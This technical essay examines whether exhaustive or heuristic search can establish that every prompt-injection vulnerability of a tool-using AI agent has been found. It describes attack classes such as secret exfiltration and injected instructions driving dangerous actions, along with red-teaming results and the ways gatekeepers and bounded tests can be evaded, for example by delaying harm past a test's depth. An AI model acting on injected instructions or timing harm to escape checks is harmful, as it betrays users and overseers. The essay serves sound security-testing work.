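# Exhaustive Enumeration and Heuristic Search as Grounds for Claiming a Complete Set of Agent Vulnerabilities

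## What it means to claim that every vulnerability has been found

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that search the web, read or write files, run commands or send email. A program runs the model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the user's request and everything that has happened so far, then chooses a tool and its arguments. The program carries out the call and adds the output to the text the model reads on the next pass. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on them instead of on the user's request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out that users tend to see only the agent's final reply, so a successful injection can do damage without their noticing.

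Developers and outside testers attack agents to find vulnerabilities, and whoever acts on the resulting list wants to know whether anything is missing. Exhaustive enumeration runs every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, or covers them all symbolically. Heuristic search uses past results to choose what to try next. It reaches longer sequences but covers only part of the space. Comparing the two methods requires a precise definition of a complete list.

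### Traces, predicates and vectors

An agent's action trace is the ordered list of tool calls it makes during a run, with their arguments. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, write it as $\tau = (t_1(a_1), \dots, t_m(a_m))$, where each $t$ is a tool and each $a$ its arguments. A predicate is an automatic check that decides whether a trace breaks a security rule. Chen and colleagues use a fine-tuned language model as the predicate, and its input includes the user's instruction and the state of the environment as well as the trace. Other testers write the predicate as ordinary code, so that the same trace always gets the same verdict.

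An attack vector is a class of violating traces that the tester counts as one route to the same kind of harm. The vulnerability set is the list of attack vectors that a test reports.

### "We found these" and "these are all"

"We found these vulnerabilities" is an existential claim. It is true if, within the limits of the test, the predicate fires on at least one trace for each listed vector. One such trace per vector is therefore enough to prove it. To confirm a trace, the tester replays it by running the recorded inputs again from a clean start and checking that the predicate fires again. It does not matter whether the tester found the trace by a lucky guess or by a month of systematic search.

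The replay, though, proves only that the predicate fired. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and separated "findings" (a predicate fired) from "verified attacks". An attack counted as verified only if untrusted text contained an injected instruction, a dangerous operation followed immediately, and the operation succeeded. Between 70 and 90 percent of their findings were coincidental patterns that failed this test.

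"These are all the vulnerabilities" is a universal claim. It is true only if every trace within the limits either passes the predicate or belongs to a vector already on the list. A single counterexample refutes it, and no number of confirmed findings can prove it. NIST, the US standards institute, has described a public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. These results leave little doubt that agents built on each model can be hijacked in at least one way, but they don't show how many other ways exist.

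A report that an agent withstood every attack in a test sounds modest, but anyone who concludes from it that the agent is secure is also claiming that every vulnerability has been found, and that there are none.

### The five parameters of a completeness claim

Let $A$ be the action set, the finite list of $b$ distinct actions that the test allows at each step, and let $d$ be the depth bound, the greatest trace length the test covers. Let $E$ be the environment and $s_0$ the state it starts in. $P$ is the predicate, with value 1 for a violation, and $\tau \sim v$ means that the tester counts $\tau$ and $v$ as the same attack vector. If the vulnerability set $V$ holds one example trace for each vector, the completeness claim is:

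$$\forall \tau \in A^{\le d}:\quad P(E(s_0,\tau)) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, v \in V \text{ with } \tau \sim v$$

The claim means that if any sequence of at most $d$ actions from $A$ is run from the start state and the result breaks a rule, the list already contains an example of the same vector.

Each parameter limits what the claim covers.

- **Action set.** Most tools accept free text, so a tester who wants a finite list has to pick particular arguments. An attack that needs a file name or an address outside that list is outside the claim.
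- **Depth bound.** An attack that takes $d+1$ steps doesn't count against the claim. This can bite early. In one group of experiments by Bhatt and colleagues, 10 percent of the attack chains had depth 2, 54 percent depth 3 and 36 percent depth 4, so a bound of three would have excluded over a third of what they found.
- **Environment and start state.** These include the files, the emails and the permissions, any filter that blocks suspicious calls, and the model itself if the model is choosing the actions. A new model version or a differently stocked inbox makes a new claim, which needs its own evidence.
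- **Predicate.** Harm that the predicate can't recognise never enters the list. A tester can have a complete list of the wrong thing.
- **Counting rule.** The relation $\sim$ decides how many vectors there are.

When all five are fixed, the number of traces is finite and running every one settles the claim, but if any is left open, it is unclear what would settle it. Chen and colleagues work with user scenarios that have no such bound, so they write, "We do not claim absolute completeness". Instead, they report how many uncovered cases turn up as the number of queries grows, plotted as a curve.

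### How the counting rule changes the total

The counting rule is the parameter that testers most easily leave unstated. Suppose a test turns up exactly four violating traces, all of which trip a predicate for secret data leaving the system:

1. read the secret file, post it to site A
2. read the secret file, post it to site B
3. list the inbox, read the secret file, post it to site A
4. read the secret file, send it by email

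| Two traces are the same vector if they have... | Groups | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| identical actions and arguments | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 |
| the same tools in the same order | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 3 |
| the same last tool | {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 2 |
| the same predicate | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 |

If a tester reports only trace 1, the list is complete under the last rule but not under the other three, even though the agent, the search and the traces are the same under all four.

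Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and attacked both versions with methods not used in that training. These attacks succeeded on up to 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and up to 11 against the other. The sample was small, and the team had chosen the tasks because they were known weak spots, but the pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If they are right, the larger total comes mostly from counting every new wording as a new attack.

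Other researchers have tried stricter counting rules. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps its attacks in a grid of risk categories and attack styles. It warns that an attacker could fill much of such a grid by applying different styles to one tool sequence, so it also counts the distinct tool sequences that succeeded. Chen and colleagues count an unsafe case as new only if preventing it takes a safety rule that the existing benchmark's cases did not already require. That seems the most useful test for a developer deciding what to fix, although the total then depends on how broadly someone words the safety rules.

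A counting rule can also be too coarse. A search program usually applies its rule through a state signature, a short summary it uses to decide whether two states or traces are the same. Under one signature that Bhatt and colleagues describe, 96 percent of an attacker's distinct requests fell into a single class because the agent had refused them all and the refusals looked alike.

### JED, a benchmark with all five parameters

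JED is a Python package that tests tool-using agents offline in a simulated environment. It also provides the evaluator for a public contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. According to *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, a participant's account, the announced hosts were OpenAI, Google and the engineering association IEEE.

JED's *Build Attacks, Test Guardrails, Evaluate Agents* lists ten tools for the agent under test: two for searching and opening web pages, three for reading, writing and deleting files, three for listing, reading and sending email, one for running shell commands and one for posting data to a web address. The participant counted 19,679 web pages and 8,746 emails in the simulated world, and some of them carry planted instructions. The traces are checked against four predicates. The points below come from JED's *Scoring* page.

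| Predicate | What it detects | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXFILTRATION | secret-like data leaves through a web post | 5 | 16 |
| UNTRUSTED_TO_ACTION | web or email content leads to a dangerous action | 5 | 16 |
| DESTRUCTIVE_WRITE | the agent overwrites or deletes the secret file | 4 | 8 |
| CONFUSED_DEPUTY | the agent sends an email the user did not ask for | 3 | 4 |

(The participant's account gives UNTRUSTED_TO_ACTION severity 4 and 8 points. The two may describe different versions of the code.)

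A contestant submits a program that searches for attacks and returns candidates. Each candidate contains only a chain of up to 32 user messages, each at most 2,000 characters long. The evaluator accepts up to 2,000 candidates. For each one, it starts a fresh environment, sends the messages, and recomputes the trace, the predicates and the cell signature. It scores only this replayed result and ignores anything the contestant's program recorded about what the messages achieved, because traces and novelty labels from the attacker are not trustworthy, according to JED's *FAQ*. A candidate that doesn't reproduce earns nothing. In the contest, each chain runs four times, against two models under two guardrail settings.

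The raw score is the sum of the points for triggered predicates plus 2 for each distinct cell. JED counts all traces with the same signature as one cell. According to JED's *Attacks Development Guide*, the signature draws on recent tool names, side effects, sources, outcomes and selected arguments, among other things. The guide also lists a hash of the user's intent, whereas the participant describes the scored cell as depending on the trace and hardly at all on wording. If the hash changes with phrasing, rewording a message could create a new cell, so the number of cells may not be a reliable count of attack vectors.

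JED therefore fixes every parameter of a completeness claim. The tester's actions are messages, the depth bound is 32 messages, and the package supplies the environment, the predicates and the counting rule. But the set of possible 2,000-character messages, though finite, is far too large to enumerate, so a tester has to cut it down to a short list first. The score also adds points only for what a contestant found, not for showing that nothing is left, so even a winning entry is a long list of claims that particular vulnerabilities exist.

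### Why both methods need snapshots and replay

A snapshot saves the environment's state so that a search can return to it later. Both of JED's environments offer snapshot, restore and reset, according to its *Competition Design* note.

Snapshots speed up enumeration because traces that begin the same way can share those steps. Ten actions and a depth of three give 1,000 full-length traces. Running each from the start takes 3,000 steps, while branching from snapshots takes 1,110. Heuristic search uses snapshots to return to a promising state without repeating the steps that led there. In JED, the submission must still include those steps, because the evaluator has only the messages and must be able to rebuild everything from a clean start.

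A faulty restore does more harm to an enumeration than to a heuristic search. In a heuristic search, it may produce a candidate that fails on replay, and the tester discards it. In an enumeration, the tester has examined a different state from the one recorded and may have marked a violating trace as safe. Nobody replays the traces marked safe, so the error stays in the proof.

Testers can partly check whether restoring a snapshot reproduces the same state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a check in which each snapshot had to yield five restored copies with identical digital fingerprints. All 144 checks passed, over 108 distinct states, and the method caught all 45 deliberately introduced errors. But a fingerprint covers only what the snapshot contains, so the copies can match even when the snapshot leaves out part of the state,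 a limit that the paper acknowledges.

The other way to get exact replay is to simplify the environment. *PartHackBench* (2026) replays from a frozen snapshot and requires states to match exactly, in an environment without networks, concurrency, permission systems, open browsing or random tool failures. Deployed agents encounter most of these. A completeness claim proved in such a setting may be sound and still not cover the conditions in which the agent will work.

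"Replay" can also mean applying the evaluator to a stored trace without running the model again, which is one of several operations that *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) distinguishes. This weaker check confirms the verdict on the recorded trace but doesn't show that the agent would do the same thing twice, which JED's procedure does test.

### Who runs the tests, and what depends on the answer

Government institutes, security companies and developers all run tests of this kind. For the contest described above, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation analysed the data with the UK AI Security Institute, several frontier laboratories and Gray Swan, the company that hosted it. Firms that deploy agents also have red teams, staff who attack the firm's systems to find weaknesses.

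The most common decision that depends on a claim of completeness is whether to treat a vulnerability as closed. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security reported a series of flaws in one vendor's coding agent. The vendor patched each one, and by his account each patch worked against the flaw he had reported, yet he kept finding new routes across the same boundary. Each report established the existential claim that a flaw existed, but treating the matter as closed after a patch required the universal claim that no other route remained, which nobody had established.

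A release decision based on a benchmark can also depend on a claim of completeness. Chen and colleagues turned the cases in three existing benchmarks into safety rules, gave those rules to the agents, and generated new test cases for the same tools. More than 20 percent of the new cases still ended in unsafe behaviour. A developer who took a pass on the benchmark to mean that no vulnerabilities remained would have been wrong about all of these cases.

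Some decisions don't require a complete list of vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's red team, which repeatedly found the same four weaknesses: missing access control, tools that run arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing network traffic and secrets stored in plain text. The team recommends controls that operate outside the model, such as blocking outgoing connections by default. If such a block holds, it stops attacks that need the connection, including ones nobody has listed. A complete list is most needed when the operator can't remove a dangerous permission because the agent needs it to do its job.

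## Why trying every trace up to a depth proves completeness

Once a tester has fixed all five parameters of a completeness claim, running every trace within its limits settles it. The proof is short, and a toy agent with four actions makes it easy to follow:

- `r` reads an untrusted note
- `s` reads a secret
- `w` waits
- `p` posts data to a web address

A trace breaks the rule if it contains a post after both an `r` and an `s`. The trace `rsp` breaks the rule, but `rps` does not, because the agent posts before it reads the secret. The tester wants to find every attack vector up to length 3.

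### The breadth-first search

Breadth-first search works in rounds, one for each trace length.

1. Save a snapshot of the start state. This is the state of the empty trace, which contains no actions.
2. In round $k$, take each trace of length $k-1$ in turn. For each of the $b$ actions, restore that trace's snapshot, carry out the action and apply the predicate. If the predicate fires, record the longer trace. Save a snapshot of the new state either way.
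3. Stop after round $d$.

For the toy agent, round 1 covers 4 traces and round 2 covers 16. None of these 20 is a violation, since a violation requires three different actions. Round 3 covers 64 traces, and the predicate is true for exactly two of them, `rsp` and `srp`. The three rounds cover 84 traces in total.

The search has to keep harmless traces as well as suspicious ones, because the verdict doesn't show how close a trace is to a violation. After round 2, `rs` and `ww` have the same verdict, although `rs` is one step away from a violation and `ww` is three. Some other kinds of testing can drop a trace early. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (Gopinath, Bendrissou et al., 2020) describes a tool that generates program inputs one byte at a time and can abandon a beginning as soon as the program under test reports that no ending would make it valid. This only works if the program distinguishes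 incomplete inputs from incorrect ones, which a security predicate normally doesn't do.

### The proof by induction

We need to prove that, for every $k$ from 0 to $d$, the search has visited every trace $\tau$ of length $k$ by the end of round $k$ and holds the correct state $E(s_0,\tau)$ for each.

For $k=0$ there is only the empty trace, and its snapshot is the start state $s_0$.

Now suppose the statement holds for some $k$ below $d$, and take any trace $\tau$ of length $k+1$. It consists of a trace $\sigma$ of length $k$ followed by an action $a$. The search has already saved the correct state for $\sigma$. Round $k+1$ tries every action from that state, including $a$, so the search visits $\tau$. Carrying out $a$ from $E(s_0,\sigma)$ produces $E(s_0,\tau)$, so the new snapshot is also correct. The statement therefore holds for $k+1$, and by induction for every length up to $d$.

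If a trace of length at most $d$ breaks the rule, the search has visited it, applied the predicate to the right state and recorded it. The record therefore contains every violating trace within the bound, so no vector can be missing when the tester groups these traces by the counting rule.

The toy agent has two vectors if the counting rule distinguishes the order of the two reads, and one if it doesn't. The search also shows that the other 82 traces are safe.

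A depth-first search, which follows one trace to full length before going back for the next, proves the same thing as a breadth-first search because it visits the same traces. But a tester who stops a breadth-first search partway through round 7 still has a complete result for depth 6, whereas an interrupted depth-first search may have fully covered only the first few depths.

Software testers have used versions of this argument for half a century. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart argued that passing a finite set of tests proves a program correct if the rule for choosing tests meets two conditions. The program must either pass every test set the rule allows or fail every one, and for every fault, at least one of those sets must expose it. Testing every possible input meets both conditions trivially.

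Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov, in *Korat*, applied exhaustive testing to Java methods. Their tool generates every input up to a small size that satisfies a method's stated requirements, skipping any with the same structure as one it already has. It then runs the method on each input and checks the output. Bounded model checking, which dates from 1999, also limits the number of steps a program may take. In an example from Reinhard (2024), *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, the checker simulates every run of a sorting program on lists of up to a chosen size and stops each run after a chosen number of steps. Reinhard also quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Exhaustive testing can show their absence, but only within its bounds.

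### Four conditions the proof depends on

The induction assumes that the action set is finite, snapshots are restored exactly, replay is deterministic and the predicate is correct. If any of these assumptions is false, the search can still finish and report a total of 84 traces.

The proof requires **a finite action set**. Each round tries every action, so with infinitely many actions the first round never ends. If `p` accepted addresses of any length, the search could not prove completeness even for traces of length 1. With a short list of addresses the proof works, but only for that list.

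The software must also cover the whole range the tester declared. Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021) used a constraint solver to generate tests within size limits and found that the limits interacted. A user could allow lists of five items, but if the limit on whole numbers was too small to number five positions, the solver would never build a list that long. They caught several mistakes of this kind by comparing the solver's tests with those from a second generator built differently.

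The search must restore each state exactly. Suppose the snapshots leave out the fact that the agent has read the note. When the search restores the state for `rs` and runs `p`, the state shows that the agent has read only the secret before posting, so the predicate marks `rsp` as safe. The same happens to `srp`. The search visits all 84 traces and reports that the agent has no vulnerabilities.

The proof assumes deterministic replay, meaning that each trace always leads to the same state. If an action can have several outcomes, one visit covers only one of them. Suppose `r` times out 10 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. The search runs `r` from the start state only once and reuses the result for all 21 traces that begin with `r`, so a timeout there makes it miss `rsp`. The search also runs `r` after `s`, and a timeout there makes it miss `srp`. It has an 18 percent chance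 of missing exactly one of these two traces and a 1 percent chance of missing both.

A tester who can control the outcome can repair the proof by treating "`r` succeeds" and "`r` times out" as two separate actions. The set then has five actions, and the induction works as before. Researchers who test multithreaded programs do something similar. A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside other parts, and the order in which threads take turns can change from one run to the next. Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, replaced the normal scheduler with their own so that their tool could choose the order and repeat it. They noted that other sources of variation could still make a replay differ, so they fixed the inputs from those sources. This makes replay exact, but the result then applies only to those inputs.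 Exact replay is harder to achieve with a language model that may answer the same text differently on each run.

The proof requires a correct predicate. Suppose the tester's predicate fires only if the agent read the note before the secret. The search finds `rsp`, but when it visits `srp`, it wrongly marks it safe. Replaying `srp` would give the same wrong verdict.

Mistakes like this can be hard to notice. Nelson and colleagues examined predicates that students at Brown University had written to check the output of sorting and matching programs. One student had switched off the code that checked for duplicates, yet the predicate failed only one test across four test suites because another part of the code caught nearly all the same errors. A search that used this predicate would return an almost complete list, with no indication that anything was missing.

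*Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) explains that, in testing theory, a test suite is "exhaustive" if every faulty system fails at least one test, "sound" if every correct system passes them all, and "complete" if it is both. A suite whose predicate misses violations is not exhaustive, however many traces the search covers, and one whose predicate flags harmless traces is not sound.

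### What happens after step 3

The induction covers only traces up to length $d$. A fourth round would add 256 traces to the toy example. Eight of these are `rsp` or `srp` with one more action on the end. Another sixteen first break the rule at step 4, and each is an old vector with an extra step, such as `wrsp`, `rpsp` or `srrp`. Half of those sixteen read the note before the secret, and the rest read the secret first.

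Whether these sixteen are new depends on the counting rule. The list has grown from 2 vectors to 26 if traces count as the same vector only when their actions are identical, because the eight longer versions of `rsp` and `srp` then count too. It still has 2 if traces are grouped by which read came first. The pattern suggests that step 5 will add nothing new either, but a fifth round could confirm that only for step 5.

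To prove it for all depths, the tester can track states instead of traces. For this rule, the toy agent has only five possible states: it has read neither item, only the note, only the secret, or both, or it has already broken the rule. The last state is permanent because later actions can't undo a violation. The table shows where each action leads from the other four.

| Current state | `r` | `s` | `w` | `p` |
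|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither read | Note read | Secret read | Neither read | Neither read |
| Note read | Note read | Both read | Note read | Note read |
| Secret read | Both read | Secret read | Secret read | Secret read |
| Both read | Both read | Both read | Both read | Violation |

The agent can reach all five states within three steps. Each of the table's 16 entries leads to one of these states, so a trace of any length must end in one of them. The agent can reach a violation only by posting after it has read both items. Checking 16 transitions is therefore enough to establish which states the agent can reach across infinitely many traces.

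The same method can prove that an agent is safe. If a developer changed `p` so that it did nothing once the agent had read both items, the entry at the bottom right would become "Both read". No entry would then lead to a violation, so no trace of any length could break the rule.

Listing every vector takes slightly more than this, because the five states don't record which item the agent read first. Splitting "Both read" and "Violation" by order gives seven states and 20 transitions to check. Checking them shows that there are two vectors at every depth. But if every distinct trace counts as a new vector, the list is infinite and no finite table can complete it.

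### Where the number of states comes from

The 84 traces alone don't justify the table. If the environment had a hidden counter and posted the secret by itself on the tenth `w` in a row, all 84 results would be the same. To rule this out, the tester has to know how the environment works or assume a limit on its number of states.

Huang and Peleska make the assumption explicit. They study tests for safety-critical control systems, such as a monitor that brakes a speeding train, and their guarantees hold for systems with at most $m$ states, where the tester supplies $m$. They use the standard lemma that, for any set of input sequences that includes the empty one, either the sequences already reach every reachable state or adding one more input to each reaches at least one new state.

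So a search of a system with $m$ states reaches every reachable state within $m-1$ steps. A tester who knew only that the toy agent had at most five states, and not how they were connected, would have to search to depth 4, which takes 340 traces instead of 84. If the tester underestimates $m$, as with the hidden counter, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Completeness thresholds

In bounded model checking, a completeness threshold is a depth that is enough to settle the question for all depths: if no violation occurs within it, none occurs at all. For a system with finitely many states, such a depth always exists. Let $R_k$ be the set of states that the system can reach in at most $k$ steps. Then

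$$R_{k+1}=R_k \;\Rightarrow\; R_j=R_k \text{ for every } j\ge k.$$

If one more step reaches no new states, later steps won't either, because they start from the same states. The first depth $k$ after which the set stops growing is therefore a completeness threshold. For the toy agent, the set contains 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5 states at depths 0 to 4, so 3 is a threshold. In a system with $m$ states, the set can grow at most $m-1$ times, so $m-1$ is always deep enough.

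For real software, the difficulty is finding a threshold small enough to use. Reinhard describes his thesis as the first study of completeness thresholds for proofs of memory safety, meaning proofs that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. He works out thresholds for simple classes of programs that go through arrays without allocating or freeing memory. The technique had been in use for 25 years by then, but these results cover only a narrow range of programs.

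AI agents add a further problem because the text the model reads gets longer with every tool call. If that text counts as part of the state, no state ever occurs twice and the set of reachable states keeps growing. The tester therefore needs a summary of the state, like the five-state table, and an argument that nothing the summary leaves out affects whether the rule is broken.

### The small-scope hypothesis

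When the threshold is unknown or too deep to reach, testers often rely on experience. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson's small-scope hypothesis is that most faults show up on some small input, so trying every input up to a small size would expose a high proportion of them. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not support a completeness claim, which requires finding every fault.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) made a related argument about programs with many settings. They reported that failures in a variety of domains came from combinations of relatively few conditions. They reasoned that if combinations of at most $n$ parameters can trigger every fault, then testing all combinations of $n$ parameters is effectively exhaustive, provided that each parameter has only a few possible values. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on estimating $n$ correctly. The toy agent's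 violation needs three different actions, so a tester who assumed two were always enough would run 20 traces, see no violation and wrongly declare the agent safe.

Some of the early experimental evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues. They used Korat to generate every legal input up to a certain size for programs that manage linked data. They then inserted faults into correct versions of the programs and measured how well the tests detected them and how much of the code and specification the tests exercised. They concluded that the approach was feasible. But nobody had designed the inserted faults to stay hidden, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well exhaustive testing detects deliberately hidden faults.

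Bindal and colleagues provide evidence about sequences of steps, which are closer to an agent's traces. They described each bug in a multithreaded program by how many forced switches between threads it needs ($c$), at how many different variables those switches happen ($v$), and how many threads have to run in a particular order ($t$). They reported that every bug in their test programs had $c\le 2$, $v\le 2$ and $t=2$, and that the bugs they found in earlier papers and public bug databases did too. In their table of 16 programs with known bugs, 14 needed at most one forced switch.

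The paper is inconsistent about the hardest of these bugs, which is in a C# library of about 1,500 lines. The table lists it with $c=2$, but according to the text it needs at least three forced switches, and the team allowed three when searching for it. If the text is right, a search that stopped at two would have missed it. The bound on variables also mattered. A search that allowed switches at only one variable finished after 30,437 runs and found nothing, while a search that allowed two variables found the bug after 47,248 runs. The first search was exhaustive within its bound, but its clean result was still misleading about the program.

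The version of the search that Bindal and colleagues call exhaustive chooses some thread orders at random, so it has a small chance of missing a bug even within its bounds. The bugs were also already known. A bug that needs twenty switches is harder to find and so less likely to be in a database, which makes known bugs look simpler than bugs in general.

The figures for agents are less encouraging than those for threads. In the experiments by Bhatt and colleagues described earlier, over a third of the attack chains reached the greatest depth. Chains that long should have been rare if short traces were enough to expose nearly everything.

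### Programs written to defeat the bound

The small-scope hypothesis is about bugs that programmers introduce by accident. An attacker who knows that the tester stops at step 3 can arrange for the harm to happen at step 4, and evidence about accidental bugs doesn't make that any less likely.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no fixed bound is safe against programs written in this way. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. A program can count down from a number $n$ and then perform a forbidden operation at step $2n+3$. However many steps the gatekeeper tests, some $n$ puts the operation later. For example, if the gatekeeper stops after 100 steps, $n=49$ puts the operation at step 101.

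Testing a fixed set of inputs fails for a similar reason. If the rule is that a program must answer every request, someone can write a program that answers every request except one that isn't in the test set.

Pérez-Acle's main theorem also covers gatekeepers that, besides running tests, read the code and use any kind of reasoning, as long as every verdict rests on finite evidence that a machine can check. With such evidence, a system can prove every violation of the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", but no system can prove compliance for every program that follows it. For two other rules, that a program must not reveal a secret and that it must eventually answer every request, no system can prove either all the cases of compliance or all the violations.

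The argument for the first rule uses Alan Turing's halting problem. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it silently, then performs the forbidden operation if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore recognise every computation that never finishes. We can recognise those that do finish by running them. Together, the two methods would decide whether any given computation finishes, which Turing proved no method can do.

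Pérez-Acle also gives an example that needs no unusual code. A program checks even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved. It passed all tests of up to a million steps.

The paper is a single-author preprint, but this part of the theorem doesn't depend much on new mathematics. Pérez-Acle describes the ingredients as classical and credits the construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

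The theorem doesn't contradict the five-state table, because it assumes programs with no limit on time or memory. Such programs can keep reaching new states forever, so there may be no completeness threshold. Pérez-Acle shows that $2^m$ steps are always enough for a program with $m$ bits of memory, including those that store its position in the code. The program has at most $2^m$ states, so if it runs for $2^m$ steps without a violation, it has repeated a state and can only go round the same loop from then on. For 64 bits, $2^m$ is already about 18 billion billion steps.

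His simulations show how different ordinary programs are from hostile ones. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6 percent performed the forbidden operation. A test of 8 steps missed up to 30.2 percent of these, depending on program length, while a test of 128 steps missed none. This fits the small-scope hypothesis well. In another simulation, he gave each of eight gatekeepers a program written specifically to defeat it. Seven gave the wrong verdict at every time limit he tried. The eighth, which ran the program for the full time allowed, was always right.

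An agent that has only the actions `r`, `s`, `w` and `p` falls in the finite case. An agent with a tool that runs arbitrary code can produce the kind of program the theorem covers. A time limit on each run makes the question decidable again, but Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running them for the full time limit. The alternative is to allow only programs in a simple form that is easy to check and to refuse the rest, including many that are safe.

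## How fast the traces multiply and what can safely be skipped

The toy agent needed only 84 traces because it had four actions and the search stopped at length 3. In general a tester has $b$ choices at every step, so there are $b^k$ traces of length $k$, and a search up to depth $d$ covers

$$N = b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b\,(b^d-1)}{b-1}.$$

To get the short form, multiply the sum by $b$ and subtract the original sum. Everything cancels except $b^{d+1}-b$.

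An agent with ten tools that take no arguments has $b=10$, which gives 1,111,110 traces up to depth 6. If each tool accepts ten different argument values, $b$ rises to 100 and the number of traces to about $1.01\times10^{12}$. If each trace takes five seconds and the tester runs them one at a time, the first search takes 64 days and the second about 160,000 years.

The five-second figure is an assumption, but realistic speeds don't change the result much. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications and made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one a second. With snapshots, each trace needs one new call, so the larger search would still take more than 30,000 years at that rate.

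### Why faster hardware buys so little depth

Nearly all the work is in the last round, which accounts for 90 percent of the traces with ten actions and 99 percent with a hundred. With $b$ actions, a machine that is $f$ times as fast can therefore search only about $\log f / \log b$ steps deeper in the same time.

Realistic action sets can be much larger than a hundred. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, used a simulated company network in which an attacking agent has five types of action, such as scanning a network or copying data out. Each type takes arguments. With $N=11$ hosts, $M=4$ networks, $S=13$ services and $D=5$ data items, the number of distinct actions is

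$$NM + 2N^2 + NS + N^2D = 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1{,}034.$$

Copying data accounts for more than half of them, because it needs a source host, a target host and a data item. The table shows the greatest depth a tester could finish in a year at five seconds per trace.

| Actions per step | One machine | 1,000 machines | 1,000,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
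| 1,034 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the 1,034 actions are impossible at any moment, since an agent can't attack a host it hasn't discovered. Ondřej and colleagues assume between 10 and 100 valid actions per state, which would move this simulator into the first two rows. The tester can safely skip invalid calls as long as a rejected call changes nothing, but has to include any call whose error message later steps depend on.

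Free-text arguments multiply the traces far faster. If an agent has a tool that runs code, for example, every possible program is a different argument for a single call. In *Growing A Test Corpus with Bonsai Fuzzing*, Vikram, Padhye and Sen (2021) wanted short test programs for students who were writing a compiler for a simplified version of Python. They considered generating every small program, but found about $10^{85}$ of them, even with at most one name chosen by the programmer, two statements per block and two levels of nesting. Many would fail the compiler's type checks, but if only one in a trillion passed, about $10^{73}$ would remain.

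### Sequences and sets

Some published counts are of unordered sets rather than traces. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that works through a catalogue of 34 techniques for constructing a prompt injection, divided into 132 sub-techniques. An injection can combine several of these, and the paper gives the number of possible combinations of each size, ignoring order. The table compares these counts with the number of ordered lists of the same length, and shows how long it would take to try each set once in one scenario at 100 attempts a minute, the rate reached in the paper with two GPUs.

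| Sub-techniques combined | Unordered sets | Ordered lists, repeats allowed | Time for the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 132 | 80 seconds |
| 2 | 8,646 | 17,424 | 86 minutes |
| 3 | 374,660 | 2,299,968 | 2.6 days |
| 6 | over 6 billion | 5.3 trillion | about 120 years |

The experiments used only the first row, and Damianakis and Psounis leave the combinations to future work. Even that sweep is complete only in a narrow sense, because it tries one generated wording for each sub-technique, and they call the space of possible wordings far too large to enumerate.

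Unordered sets make sense for features that appear together in one piece of text, but usually not for tool calls, because reading a secret before posting differs from reading it afterwards. Ten tools give a million traces of length 6 but only 210 sets of six different tools. A tester who reports covering "all combinations of six tools" may have run either a million tests or 210.

### Merging equal states

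The researchers estimate that the simulated network has roughly $7.8\times10^{17}$ states. If every action were always valid, it would have $1.2\times10^{18}$ traces of length 6, so some of those traces would have to end in the same state. When two traces reach the same state, the tester can continue from one and drop the other.

This is safe if the two states behave alike from then on. Write $s\equiv s'$ when the search treats two states as equal. The condition is

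$$s\equiv s' \;\Rightarrow\; P(s)=P(s') \text{ and } E(s,a)\equiv E(s',a) \text{ for every } a\in A.$$

The two states must get the same verdict, and each action must lead from them to states that also count as equal. By induction, every continuation then gets the same verdict whichever of the two states it starts from.

A tester breaks this condition by comparing too little. Suppose the search compares only the files and the mailbox. Reading a secret changes neither, so the search treats an agent that has just read one as if it had done nothing. It never explores what the agent could do with the secret, and it reports no leaks.

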